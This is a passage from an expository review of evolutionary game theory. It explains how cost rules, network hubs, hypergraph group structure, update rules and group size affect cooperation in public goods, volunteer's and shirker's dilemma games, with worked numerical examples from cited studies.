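So far, the total cost has been either fixed or proportional to the number of games. The total benefit can vary in the same way. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, studied players who can produce a good for their neighbours but get nothing back from their own production. For a producer with k neighbours, they focus on three kinds of good:

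| Benefits and costs | Total cost to the producer | Benefit to each neighbour | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both proportional to k | ck | b | Giving every person in need as much blood as possible |
| Both fixed | c | b/k | Dividing one donation of blood among them |
| Proportional benefit, fixed cost | c | b | Looking after a park |

The two-player public goods game fits this scheme exactly, with b = r/2 and c = 1 − r/2. A fixed cost per game corresponds to the case where benefit and cost are both proportional, and a fixed cost per individual corresponds to the case where both are fixed. The match is only approximate in larger groups, because the benefits also reach players two steps away.

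McAvoy and colleagues derived a general condition for when weak selection favours producers, meaning that one producer is more likely to take over a population of non-producers than one non-producer is to take over a population of producers. When players update by comparing themselves with a random neighbour, selection favours producers if a randomly chosen producer has a higher payoff, on average, than a random neighbour of that producer. The producer is chosen with probability proportional to their number of neighbours, and the average is over the arrangements of producers and non-producers that arise when payoffs don't affect copying.

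A player with 100 neighbours has 50 times the weight of a player with two. Production can spread because it raises the payoffs of well-connected players, even if it lowers those of most others.

When benefits and costs are both proportional to the number of neighbours, producers can succeed only if the benefit b exceeds the cost c, so once everyone produces, each player with k neighbours earns a positive payoff of k(b − c). With a fixed cost, selection can favour producers even if b is below c. If the benefit is also fixed, production with b below c has a total cost to the population that exceeds its total benefit.

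In a "rich club" network, for example, a few central players are linked to everyone and the rest are linked only to the central players. With 6 central and 600 peripheral players, the formulas of McAvoy and colleagues give a critical ratio b/c of about 25 when benefits and costs are both proportional, but about 0.47 when both are fixed.

Selection therefore favours a fixed good that costs 1 and yields 0.5. Once everyone produces it, each central player earns about 49 and each peripheral player loses almost 1. The population loses 303 in total, compared with 0 if nobody produced anything.

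Such a good can spread, for example, on a star with one hub and 499 other players, where b = 0.1 and c = 1. A lone producer at the edge loses 1 unit, but under weak selection the hub may still copy this player by chance, and a few others may then copy the hub. Once 11 players at the edge are producers, a producing hub earns more than anyone else, and selection favours further spread.

A non-producer who appears after that has little chance of spreading. The hub earns 48.9 when everyone produces, so it is unlikely to copy a player at the edge, who loses about 1 by producing and nothing by not producing. McAvoy and colleagues also studied stronger selection on this star, with rare random changes of strategy. At the selection strength that most favoured producers, everyone was a producer about 64% of the time.

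### Which update rules allow this

These losses depend on imitation, since a producer who considered only their own prospects would stop producing immediately. The kind of imitation also matters, as death-birth updating never favours producers on a single star.

On the rich club above, death-birth updating raises the critical ratio for fixed goods from about 0.47 to about 57, because it compares players two steps apart. Two steps from a peripheral player usually lead to another peripheral player, so the central players' wealth rarely affects the comparison. But on several stars with linked hubs, the critical ratio can be very low under death-birth updating too. Whether harmful goods spread therefore depends on the combination of network and update rule.

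Such outcomes also occur in randomly generated networks. McAvoy and colleagues built a million networks of 100 players by preferential attachment, with each new player linking to one existing player. When players compared themselves with a random neighbour, fixed goods often had a critical ratio below 1. At that ratio, most players were worse off if everyone produced than if nobody did.

The losses were less widespread in a real network of 379 scientists linked by joint papers, where players compared their own payoff with those of all their neighbours. Fixed goods spread if b/c exceeded 2.57, compared with 7.21 when benefits and costs were both proportional, so their spread always increased total wealth. But at 2.57, 75 scientists were worse off than if nobody had produced anything. The ratio had to reach 34 before everyone was better off.

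The central players could compensate the others by contributing more. On the rich club, however, if they contribute enough to leave nobody worse off, the fixed good becomes nearly proportional and spreads much less easily. Another remedy is a tax, where each producer puts a fraction θ of the benefit into a pool that the whole population shares. This multiplies the critical ratio by 1/(1 − θ). On a star of 100 players with b = 2 and c = 1, the tax must be about one half to ensure that nobody loses, which roughly doubles the critical ratio.

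### Contributions that fall or rise with the number of neighbours

The two cost rules are special cases of the many ways a player's contribution can depend on their position. *The evolutionary public goods game on scale-free networks with heterogeneous investment* (2010) made each cooperator's contribution proportional to k^β, where k is their number of neighbours, and scaled the amounts to average 1 if everyone cooperated. A player with 100 neighbours contributes a fiftieth as much as a player with two neighbours when β = −1, and 50 times as much when β = 1.

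Negative values of β strongly promoted cooperation and positive values strongly reduced it. The average contribution would be the same for every β, so the result supports the view that the distribution of contributions among players matters. In terms of contributions to each group, a fixed cost per game corresponds to β = 0 and a fixed cost per individual to roughly β = −1. Asking hubs to contribute more than others to each group makes cooperation expensive for the players whom others are most likely to copy.

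Contributions can also depend on the group. In *Role of Investment Heterogeneity in the Cooperation on Spatial Public Goods Game* (Yuan and Xia, 2014), players on a lattice contribute more to groups with a larger proportion of cooperators. Making contributions depend more strongly on this proportion lowered both the survival threshold and the dominance threshold, and coexistence nearly disappeared when the dependence was strong. Cooperation improved because every cooperator follows the same rule, which reduces what they lose to defectors, so the result is little evidence about whether some players should always contribute more than others.

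### When players copy the amount as well

In the models described so far, players copy the decision to cooperate but not the amount they contribute. Flores and colleagues made both part of the strategy in *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, so anyone who copied a cooperator also adopted that cooperator's contribution. Their 10,000 players occupied a lattice, and each earned a payoff only from the group centred on them.

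They first gave all cooperators the same contribution. Since payoffs grow with the contribution c, doubling c has the same effect on the Fermi rule as halving the noise. On the square lattice, this version of the game has an optimal level of noise and therefore an optimal contribution:

| Contribution of every cooperator | Approximate survival threshold (r) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 4.58 |
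| 2 | 4.8 |

Flores and colleagues then mixed cooperators who contributed 0.5, 1 or 2 units. Without defectors, the lowest contributors acted like defectors towards the others and took over when r was 3.7. But when defectors were present, cooperators who contributed 2 could survive slightly below r = 4.8 if they lived next to those who contributed 0.5, whose contributions helped support them. At the same r, isolated clusters of the high contributors died out.

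The high contributors also took space from the low contributors, who resisted defectors better. As a result, there were fewer cooperators overall than if every cooperator had contributed 0.5. Flores and colleagues compare the high contributors' behaviour to parasitism.

Whether unequal contributions reduce cooperation depends on what they are compared with. When r was below 5, the mixed population had more cooperators than one in which all cooperators contributed 2. When contributions ranged from the optimum downwards, cooperation was the same as if all cooperators had contributed the optimum. Only contributions above the optimum reduced cooperation, and only when r was between about 4.4 and 5.

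An earlier model with contributions spread evenly around 1 found that a wider spread lowered the survival threshold. Flores and colleagues explain that a wide enough spread includes contributions near the optimum of 0.4. Cooperation could then persist through players who contributed that amount, without any lasting benefit from inequality itself.

The harm may not carry over to the full game with five overlapping groups. On the triangular lattice, larger contributions always lowered the survival threshold, and unequal contributions need not harm cooperation there. Like the triangular lattice, the full group game on the square lattice has no optimal noise level above zero, so there is no similar reason for large contributions to be a disadvantage.

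### Who gains when hubs pay less

The inequality in contributions that most clearly helps cooperation is one that favours hubs, with well-connected players paying no more in total than anyone else. *Seeking the roots of collective cooperation* (2008), a press release about the original study, mentions that diversity also affects how wealth is distributed. A star with 100 players around the hub shows how large this effect can be when everyone cooperates and r = 1.5:

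| | Fixed cost per game | Fixed cost per individual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hub pays | 101 | 1 |
| Hub's net payoff | 50.5 | 38.0 |
| Each other player pays | 2 | 1 |
| Each other player's net payoff | 1 | 0.125 |

Under a fixed cost per game, everyone makes a 50% profit on their contributions. Under a fixed cost per individual, the hub earns 38 times its contribution and receives three quarters of the population's total gain. The others make a 12.5% profit, and if r is below about 1.33, they lose money even though everyone cooperates.

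In the two-player game, such losses can arise under conditions where cooperation spreads. Pacheco and colleagues found that at r = 1.25 a fixed total cost favours cooperators from almost any starting level of cooperation. But when everyone cooperates, a player whose only two neighbours are hubs with 40 neighbours each gets a payoff of about −0.34, compared with 0 when everyone defects. The population as a whole still gains, since every unit contributed becomes 1.25 units, but the gain goes to the hubs and comes partly from their poorest neighbours.

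## What happens when groups are separated from social ties

In most of the network models so far, every player forms a group with all their neighbours, so comparing networks cannot separate the effect of belonging to many groups from the effect of group size. People also rarely involve everyone they know in a single task, as *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities* points out. A scientist with 100 co-authors, for example, has typically written many papers with a few of them at a time.

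### Groups as a list of memberships

The alternative is to start from a list of who belongs to which group. Battiston and colleagues give a small example with five people and four groups. Written as a table, with 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member, it looks like this:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Group size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
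| Group 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Group 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Groups joined | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

Group size and the number of groups each person joins can now vary separately. For instance, a modeller can give every group three members and still let some people join one group and others fifty.

The two common ways to draw such a table are as a bipartite graph and as a hypergraph. A bipartite graph has one set of points for people and another for groups, with a line from each person to each group they belong to. A hypergraph has points only for people, and each group is a hyperedge, a link that can join more than two of them. Both contain the same information as the table.

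An ordinary network contains less. If we link everyone who shares a group, we get the links A–B, A–C, B–C, A–D, C–D and C–E. The network now has a triangle A–C–D that looks just like the triangle A–B–C, although A, C and D never met as a group of three. If each person then forms a group with all their neighbours, the four original groups turn into five others:

| Centre of the group | Members | Size |
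| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| B | A, B, C | 3 |
| C | A, B, C, D, E | 5 |
| D | A, C, D | 3 |
| E | C, E | 2 |

C belongs to all five of these groups, compared with three of the original ones. With r = 1.5 and a fixed cost per game, C would lose a net 1 unit per round by contributing to the original groups and 2.6 units by contributing to the new ones.

In the usual hypergraph models, players copy members of their own groups, so they can copy anyone who affects their payoff, unlike on the square lattice. Sheng and colleagues note that the linear game on a hypergraph therefore reduces to pairwise games on ordinary links.

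### Physicists and their papers

In *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale* (2010), Gómez-Gardeñes, Romance and colleagues compared the two definitions of a group in a real network of 13,861 physicists and 19,465 papers. Each paper's authors formed a group in one version, while in the other every physicist formed a group with all their co-authors. Papers had 2.76 authors on average, and very few had many. Physicists had 6.44 co-authors on average, so groups in the second version averaged 7.44 members, and those around the best-connected physicists were far larger.

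Players could copy any co-author in both versions, so only the groups differed. The simulations used both cost rules and three update rules:

- the Fermi rule
- the Moran rule, under which a player picks a neighbour with a probability proportional to payoff and copies them, even if they earned less than the player did
- best-neighbour imitation, under which a player copies their highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more

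In all six combinations, cooperation began at a lower r and spread faster when the groups were real papers. The difference was largest under the Moran rule.

Much of this gain must come from smaller groups, as Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues acknowledge. They compared the two versions at the same r. At r = 2, r divided by the average group size is 0.72 for papers and 0.27 for groups of co-authors, and papers with two authors pose no dilemma. The study shows that the usual definition of a group can greatly overstate the r that cooperation needs, but it does not show that the way real groups overlap itself helps cooperation.

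With a fixed cost per individual, cooperation sometimes spread even when r was below 1. Physicists with many papers put so little into each that Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues describe them as free-riders in practice. Their co-authors see these physicists' high total income and copy their decision to contribute. The population as a whole loses, as it did with the fixed goods that McAvoy and colleagues studied.

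### Groups of equal size

To separate memberships from group size, three of the same researchers built artificial populations of 5,000 players for *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities*. All groups in a run were the same size, with three, four or five members. Players joined the population one at a time, and each newcomer founded a group with existing players. When newcomers picked partners at random, everyone ended up in a similar number of groups. When they preferred partners who already belonged to many groups, memberships followed a power law with exponent −3, and a few hubs belonged to far more groups than the rest. The average number of memberships was the same in both cases.

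Half the players started as cooperators. In the main simulations, a player compared total payoffs with a random partner and could copy the partner's strategy only if the partner had earned more. Each run lasted about 50,000 rounds, followed by another 10,000 to measure cooperation. The results are averages over 100 starting positions.

Under a fixed cost per game, cooperation began near r/G = 0.5 in both kinds of population. As r/G increased further, cooperation rose sharply where memberships were nearly equal and slowly where they were scale-free, especially in groups of four and five. Hubs therefore did not help cooperation start at a lower r/G, and they made full cooperation harder to reach.

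The averages don't show how individual runs ended. Every run with nearly equal memberships ended with either all cooperators or all defectors, whereas some runs with scale-free memberships ended in full cooperation and others with the two strategies coexisting. The runs with coexistence had fewer cooperators when groups were larger.

With a fixed cost per individual, which makes cooperating much less costly for hubs, scale-free populations now began to cooperate near r/G = 0.2, while the nearly equal ones still started near 0.5. At high r/G, though, the nearly equal populations had more cooperators in groups of four and five, because cooperators and defectors coexisted more often in the scale-free ones as groups grew.

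Part of the scale-free populations' head start brings them no benefit. When r/G is 0.2, r is 0.6 in groups of three and 0.8 in groups of four, so contributions produce less than was put in. In groups of five, r is 1 and contributions break even.

The study attributes the earlier success of scale-free networks to their mixture of group sizes. This is plausible when the cost per game is fixed, since the many small groups in the 2008 simulations by Santos and colleagues posed a milder dilemma than the average group.

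But the overlap between groups changed as well. When everyone forms a group with all their neighbours, linked players share at least two groups, while most pairs of partners in the artificial populations share only one. Perc and colleagues report that Peña and Rochat, who varied group sizes and memberships separately, found this overlap to be a key factor for cooperation.

The populations with larger groups were also denser. The average player belonged to as many groups as each group had members, and so had about 6 encounters per round with groups of three, 12 with groups of four and 20 with groups of five. Pacheco and colleagues had found that hubs in two-player games lose most of their benefit when players have more than about ten neighbours. Density, group size or both could therefore explain why scale-free populations did worse with groups of four and five.

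### Results under other update rules

The same study repeated the comparison with the Moran rule and with best-neighbour imitation:

| Update rule | Fixed cost per game | Fixed cost per individual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random partner, copied only if better off | Same start; nearly equal memberships then do better | Scale-free starts earlier; nearly equal overtakes in groups of 4 and 5 |
| Moran | No difference | Scale-free starts earlier, but by less |
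| Best neighbour | Same start; nearly equal reaches full cooperation sooner | Scale-free starts as soon as r exceeds 0; nearly equal reaches full cooperation much sooner |

Under all three rules, scale-free memberships made cooperation start earlier when the cost per individual was fixed, but gave no advantage when the cost per game was fixed.

Under best-neighbour imitation, average cooperation in scale-free populations stayed near 50% over a range of r/G. This average is misleading, because each run ended within a few rounds with either everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, about equally often. Since half the players started as cooperators, the researchers suspect that the hubs' initial strategies decided the result. Cooperation at an r close to zero in these populations would then reflect the influence of a few players who happened to start as cooperators, not any benefit from cooperating.

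### Hypergraphs in which hubs hinder cooperation

In these studies, players still chose whom to copy from an ordinary network of partners. In *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks*, Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues (2020) had players copy members of their own groups instead. A player picks one of their groups at random and compares payoffs with its highest earner. The larger the difference, the more likely the player is to copy that member. Cooperators pay a fixed cost per game, and payoffs are averaged over all of a player's games.

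The researchers placed 1,000 players in groups of two, three, four or five, using one size at a time. When memberships were random, without hubs, the game behaved much as in a well-mixed population, where cooperation needs r/G to exceed 1. In sparse hypergraphs, with about seven groups per player, some cooperators survived at a lower r/G. This threshold rose towards 1 as the number of groups increased. It did not change when players copied a random member of the group instead of the highest earner.

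Moderately unequal memberships did not change the threshold either. With scale-free memberships, the threshold moved closer to 1 as inequality grew. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that hubs inhibit cooperation. More precisely, hubs removed the benefit of a sparse structure and returned the population to the well-mixed result.

They attribute the survival of cooperators below r/G = 1 to partly isolated regions, where few defectors can reach them. Hubs belong to groups all over the population, so they connect these regions and reduce their isolation. Kleineberg found the same weakness in compact groups of cooperators in pairwise games.

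Density explains some of the result too. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues kept the total number of groups constant, and as inequality increased, fewer players effectively took part in them. The remaining players formed a denser hypergraph, which raises the threshold even without hubs. Increasing inequality while keeping the density among active players constant would separate the effect of inequality from that of density.

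Averaged payoffs also weaken hubs, as they do in pairwise games. But averaging may not fully explain why hubs are harmful here, because Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues say that hubs are not harmful in this way on traditional networks under the same dynamics. On those networks, hubs also create groups of very different sizes.

Burgio, Matamalas and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions*. Their analysis of when a strategy can survive suggests that in populations with unequal structure, reciprocity between players grows as groups get larger. This does not directly contradict the result from Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues, which compares unequal populations with equal ones, not larger groups with smaller ones.

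### Hypergraphs in which hubs help

*Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* finds that scale-free hypergraphs promote cooperation. It combines two kinds of game. Each of 2,400 players belongs to an average of six pairs and two groups of three. In pairs, the second contribution is worth half as much as the first (ω = 0.5). In groups of three, each contribution is worth 1.5 times as much as the one before (ω = 1.5). With r = 2.2, contributors get back the following amounts from the 1 unit they pay:

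| Others who already contribute | Return in a pair | Return in a group of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 2 | – | 1.65 |

In a pair, a player gains by contributing only if the other does not, so the two are in a snowdrift game, whereas in a group of three, a player gains by contributing only if at least one other member does.

The study's formulas imply that in a well-mixed population with this mixture of games, cooperators can spread from small numbers once r exceeds about 2.18. They coexist with defectors until r reaches about 2.67, and above that everyone cooperates. Hypergraphs where everyone belongs to the same number of groups gave nearly the same result. The researchers attribute this to the update rule, under which players compare total payoffs with one random member of a random group and follow the Fermi rule. They caution that these hypergraphs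 may not behave like well-mixed populations under other rules.

On scale-free hypergraphs, cooperation began at a lower r. The outcome also depended more on chance and the starting point, since the same r could lead to two different stable mixtures, or to a mixture in some runs and a single strategy in others. According to the study, hubs tend to gather players with the same strategy around them, so a cooperator meets more cooperators than their share of the population would suggest.

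Whether the hypergraph helped or hindered cooperation depended on which players cooperated first. In one set of simulations, 5% of the population cooperated at the start. Full cooperation appeared at a much lower r than in a well-mixed population when these were the players with the most memberships, and at a higher r when they were the players with the fewest.

The researchers also varied whether the players in many pairs were also in many groups of three. When they were, cooperation needed a lower r, and the effect was stronger with larger hubs. When the players in many pairs were in few groups of three, the threshold was about the same as when the two numbers were unrelated, and still lower than on equal hypergraphs. In all these runs, however, the hubs started as cooperators, so the results show what influential cooperators can achieve, not how often cooperation would emerge by itself.

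### Why the results disagree

The cost rule matters in the 2011 study, but it cannot explain why hubs helped in the nonlinear study. Cooperators in the nonlinear study contribute to every group, and under that rule the 2011 study found that nearly equal populations did as well or better. Averaging payoffs may have weakened hubs for Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues, but it cannot explain the difference either, because the 2011 and nonlinear studies both used total payoffs.

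The shape of the returns is a more likely reason. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Group Cooperation on Heterogeneous Higher-Order Networks*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a linear public goods game and a nonlinear snowdrift game for groups. They found that strongly unequal memberships may inhibit cooperation in the public goods game but can favour it in the snowdrift game, and they attribute the difference to the payoffs. Three quarters of the games in the nonlinear study have two players, and these are snowdrift games when r is near the well-mixed threshold, so that study's result fits the pattern.

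A second experiment by Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues supports this explanation. Its populations had 5,000 players, with scale-free memberships and groups of three, five or seven. As in the nonlinear study, players followed the Fermi rule, compared total payoffs and paid a fixed cost per game, but returns were linear. Cooperation dominated when r/G was above 1 and fell quickly below it, faster in larger groups, so hubs did little to sustain cooperation below the well-mixed threshold when returns were linear. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies built their groups differently. The nonlinear study reports results on scale-free hypergraphs for only one pair of ω values. Repeating those simulations with ω = 1 would be a better test.

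The studies also measure success differently. The 2011 study averages cooperation over all runs. In its part on correlated memberships, the nonlinear study looks for the lowest r at which at least one stable outcome has more than 80% cooperators. The scale-free populations of 2011 would look better by that standard than their averages suggest, because some of their runs reached full cooperation soon after it became possible. The studies may therefore disagree partly because one measures how much cooperation occurs on average and the other measures whether hubs make high cooperation possible.

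The starting state contributes to this difference, because defecting hubs are an obstacle and these runs start with cooperating hubs instead. It does not explain the whole difference, since scale-free hypergraphs also lowered the threshold in runs without this starting state.

The effect of the update rule is harder to assess. In the 2011 study, which did not include the Fermi rule, switching rules could remove the disadvantage of scale-free memberships but never turned it into an advantage under a fixed cost per game. Lin, Zhou and Fang (2026), in *Structure-aware imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, say that the effect of imitation rules on hypergraphs, and their interaction with group structure, is still poorly understood.

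### Copying from successful groups and joining them

In a hypergraph, players can compare groups as well as individuals. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *When groups attract*, studied three rules for choosing whom to copy. In each, a player first picks one of their groups and then picks a member of it, possibly themselves:

- individual-biased: the group is random, but players prefer successful members
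- group-biased: players prefer groups with a high average payoff, but the member is random
- both: players prefer successful groups and successful members within them

Under weak selection, with occasional random changes of strategy, Wang and colleagues calculated the r/G above which cooperators make up more than half the population on average. Suppose the population is large, each player belongs to k groups of size G, and no two players share more than one group. The approximate thresholds are then:

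| Rule | Lowest r/G | With k = 3 and G = 3 | With k = 5 and G = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual-biased | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | k(G + 1)/[k(G + 1) + G − 1] | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Group-biased | k/(k + G − 1) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Defectors always earn 1 unit more than cooperators in the same group, so a preference for successful members favours defection. But a group with n cooperators has an average payoff of (r − 1)n/G, which rises with n when r is above 1. Players who look for successful groups therefore tend to find cooperators.

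The group-biased threshold also rules out the wasteful cooperation that can arise under a fixed cost per individual. Multiplying the threshold by G gives r = Gk/(k + G − 1), which is never below 1, so in these populations group-biased copying can favour cooperation only when contributions produce at least as much as they cost.

Wang and colleagues also calculated thresholds for 24 real populations of 31 to 510 people, including co-authors, email contacts and politicians. Group-biased copying had the lowest threshold in all 24. In the five political populations, the average threshold, r/G, was 0.10 with group-biased copying, 0.85 with both preferences and 1.21 with individual-biased copying. These differences are larger than most of the differences between equal and unequal memberships, but the study does not isolate the effect of hubs in these populations.

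It does include a simple case with a hub. If the whole population forms one group, there is no other group to compare it with, and cooperators never exceed half the population when all three rules are in use and players copy the rule along with the strategy. When several groups share one member, cooperators can become the majority at r/G = 1. The shared member can adopt cooperation from the most successful group and pass it on to the others. In the model of Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues, links between distant groups exposed cooperators to defectors, but here such links spread cooperation.

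In all these models, memberships stay fixed while strategies change. *Payoff-Driven Coevolution and Oscillatory Dynamics in Hypergraph* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets players with higher payoffs join more groups. Players prefer to join profitable groups and leave unprofitable ones, and groups dissolve if they go long enough without cooperators. Since defectors earn more than cooperators in the same group, they can join more groups and are more likely to become hubs.

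Cooperation lasted only if memberships responded to payoffs at a moderate rate. If they responded too strongly, defectors entered cooperative groups and destroyed them, and if they responded too weakly, cooperators could not gain enough new groups to expand. In some simulations, cooperation repeatedly grew, attracted defectors and collapsed.

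## How the size of groups affects cooperation

In most of the comparisons so far, group size varied along with something else. A simpler test is to give every group in a population the same size G and compare populations with small groups to populations with large ones. Even then, the effect of group size on cooperation depends on what stays constant as G grows.

### What to hold constant

Suppose one player contributes one unit. If the multiplication factor r is fixed at 3, the contribution produces 3 units for the group to share, so each member gets less in a larger group. If r/G is fixed at 0.6, where G is the group size, each member gets 0.6 units however large the group is.

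| Group size | Contributor's net loss, r = 3 | Gain to all others, r = 3 | Contributor's net loss, r/G = 0.6 | Gain to all others, r/G = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 59.4 |

In a well-mixed population, cooperators need the multiplication factor r to exceed the group size G, so cooperation is harder in larger groups if r is fixed. If r/G is fixed instead, group size has no effect. When r/G is below 1, for example, cooperators die out at the same speed in groups of 100 as in groups of five, even though the larger groups lose far more when cooperation fails.

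*Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) compares a public goods game, in which the benefit of full cooperation grows in proportion to group size, with a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which that benefit stays the same but more people have to cooperate to reach it. The study therefore predicts that larger groups will cooperate more in the first game and less in the second. This prediction assumes that players care how much the whole group can gain, but that potential gain makes no difference to imitators in a well-mixed population.

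In structured populations, imitators can produce both results too. Under the group-biased copying that Wang and colleagues studied, where players copy a random member of a successful group, the lowest r/G that favours cooperation is 3/(G + 2) if each player belongs to three groups in a large, sparse population:

| Group size | Lowest r/G | Lowest r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 2.25 |
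| 10 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 2.88 |

In the same model, larger groups can seem to hurt or help cooperation, depending on whether r or r/G is held fixed. When r is fixed at 2.5, selection favours cooperation in groups of up to nine, but when r/G is fixed at 0.4, it does so only in groups of six or more.

Cooperation is sometimes highest in medium-sized groups. Wang and colleagues joined several groups through one shared member, set r/G to 1, and let players copy each other's imitation rules as well as their strategies. As the number of groups increased, the group size with the most cooperation settled at seven. When each group instead sent one member to a common group, the best size tested, from a range of 2 to 20, fell from nine to five as the number of groups rose. Across 16,469 artificial populations of 100 players, cooperation rose slightly with average group size and then declined.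 One likely reason for the decline is that very large groups in a small population contain mostly the same people, so players have few distinct groups to compare.

Cooperation can also do worst in medium-sized groups. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) fixed r at 5 and allowed contributions to reinforce one another. Cooperation did well in small groups, where there was little or no dilemma, but declined in medium-sized groups and recovered in large ones.

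The simpler synergy game, in which each contribution is worth ω times the one before, shows how this can happen. With r = 5 and ω = 1.1 in a well-mixed population, cooperators need the following share of the population before they can spread:

| Group size | Share of cooperators needed |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | none |
| 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 50 | 48% |
| 100 | 31% |

As the group grows, the effect of sharing the benefit among more people at first outweighs the synergy, but in larger groups the synergy outweighs it. This requires an extreme assumption, though, with the last contribution in a group of 100 worth about 12,500 times as much as the first.

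### When one volunteer is enough

Some goods need only one contributor, however many benefit. For example, if one animal gives the alarm, the whole group can flee. In the volunteer's dilemma, each member receives a benefit b if at least one member volunteers at a cost c, and nothing otherwise. The benefit to each member and the number of volunteers needed stay the same as the group grows.

Volunteering changes the outcome only if nobody else volunteers. If each of the other G − 1 members stays out with probability q, this happens with probability q^(G−1). A mixture of volunteers and non-volunteers is stable when the expected benefit of stepping in equals its cost:

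b × q^(G−1) = c, so q = (c/b)^(1/(G−1)).

This is the equilibrium that Archetti and Scheuring give for a large well-mixed population. The chance that nobody in the group volunteers is q multiplied by itself G times, or (c/b)^(G/(G−1)). If volunteering costs half the benefit, the results are:

| Group size | Chance that a given member volunteers | Average number of volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers |
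| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.80 | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 0.74 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.70 | 50% |

The chance of failure rises from 25% with two players to 46% with ten, but adding another 90 players raises it by only about four percentage points.

A volunteer always gets b − c, which here is half of b. In a stable mixture everyone else must do equally well on average, so the average payoff is the same at every group size. Members of larger groups go without the good more often, but they also volunteer less often. But larger groups fall further short of what they could get. If exactly one member volunteered every time, the average payoff would be 0.75b in a pair and 0.95b in a group of ten.

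Even when volunteers share the cost, cooperation is rare in large groups. Archetti and Scheuring describe a version of the game with cost sharing in which the proportion of cooperators falls roughly as 1/G, where G is the group size, and becomes negligible in groups of several hundred.

Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, proved that if the good requires a fixed number of contributors greater than one, both the expected payoff and the chance of obtaining the good fall as the group grows. Their result applies to the best equilibrium in which all players behave alike.

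### When the group can afford only a few shirkers

A group of ten that needs nine contributors can tolerate one shirker. If it grows to thirty, it may still need nine contributors, or it may still tolerate only one shirker and so need twenty-nine. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2023) studies the second possibility. One of its examples is a hacker who attacks an organisation only if enough employees have ignored security instructions.

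For any given group size, this game is identical to one with a minimum number of volunteers. But its results change differently as the group grows. Suppose the good is worth 1 to each member, contributing costs 0.2 and the group tolerates one shirker:

| Group size | Contributors in the stable mixture | Contributors needed to reach it | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 0.79 |
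| 10 | 97% | 73% | 0.78 |
| 30 | 99% | 91% | 0.77 |

Larger groups contain a higher proportion of contributors, and in this example they obtain the good slightly more often (97% of the time in groups of thirty, against 96% in groups of three). But their average payoff is lower, and a population needs far more contributors at the start to avoid ending up with none. Peña and colleagues prove that the last two effects hold generally. In very large groups, almost any population that starts with a noticeable share of shirkers ends with everyone shirking.

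If the cost of contributing is high enough, the stable mixture also disappears above a certain group size. With a cost of 0.2 and five tolerated shirkers, cooperation can persist only in groups of up to 22.

### Large groups on a lattice

All these calculations assume random groups. Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, ran the linear game on the square lattice with groups of 5 to 445 players. Each group consists of a player and the surrounding area, so every player belongs to G overlapping groups. The lattices had between 400 and 1,600 players along each side, and some simulations lasted ten million rounds. Szolnoki and Perc scaled the noise to the number of groups, with K/G = 0.1, and tested three ranges within which players could copy others:

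- their four nearest neighbours
- everyone in the group centred on them
- everyone in any of their groups

The lowest r/G at which cooperators survived fell as groups grew. It showed no sign of returning to 1, the value for a well-mixed population, even in very large groups, where each player interacted with hundreds of others. It fell most when players could copy only their nearest neighbours and least when they could copy anyone in any of their groups.

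A rough calculation shows why the r/G needed for cooperation can fall as groups grow. Consider a cooperator and a neighbouring defector on either side of a straight border between the two strategies. With groups of five, the cooperator's groups contain on average 2.2 more contributors than the defector's. Each extra contributor is worth r/G, so the cooperator earns more if 2.2 × r/G exceeds the contribution of 1, or r/G is above 0.45. With roughly round groups of 301, the difference is about 17 contributors, and the required r/G is only about 0.06. The number of extra contributors grows roughly with the square root of G, so the required r/G falls, but the required r still rises from about 2.3 to 18.

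Szolnoki and Perc found that in large groups, clusters of cooperators at first easily defeated the defectors at their borders. But as defectors became rare, the remaining ones were in groups where nearly everyone contributed. They began to earn more than the cooperators around them, then spread and took over.

The payoffs of a lone defector surrounded by cooperators fit this account. At G = 5 and r/G = 0.74, the defector earns about 0.56 more per group than the cooperator next to it. At G = 301 and r/G = 0.24, the difference is almost 1 because the two belong to nearly all the same groups, so they receive almost the same income, but only the cooperator contributes.

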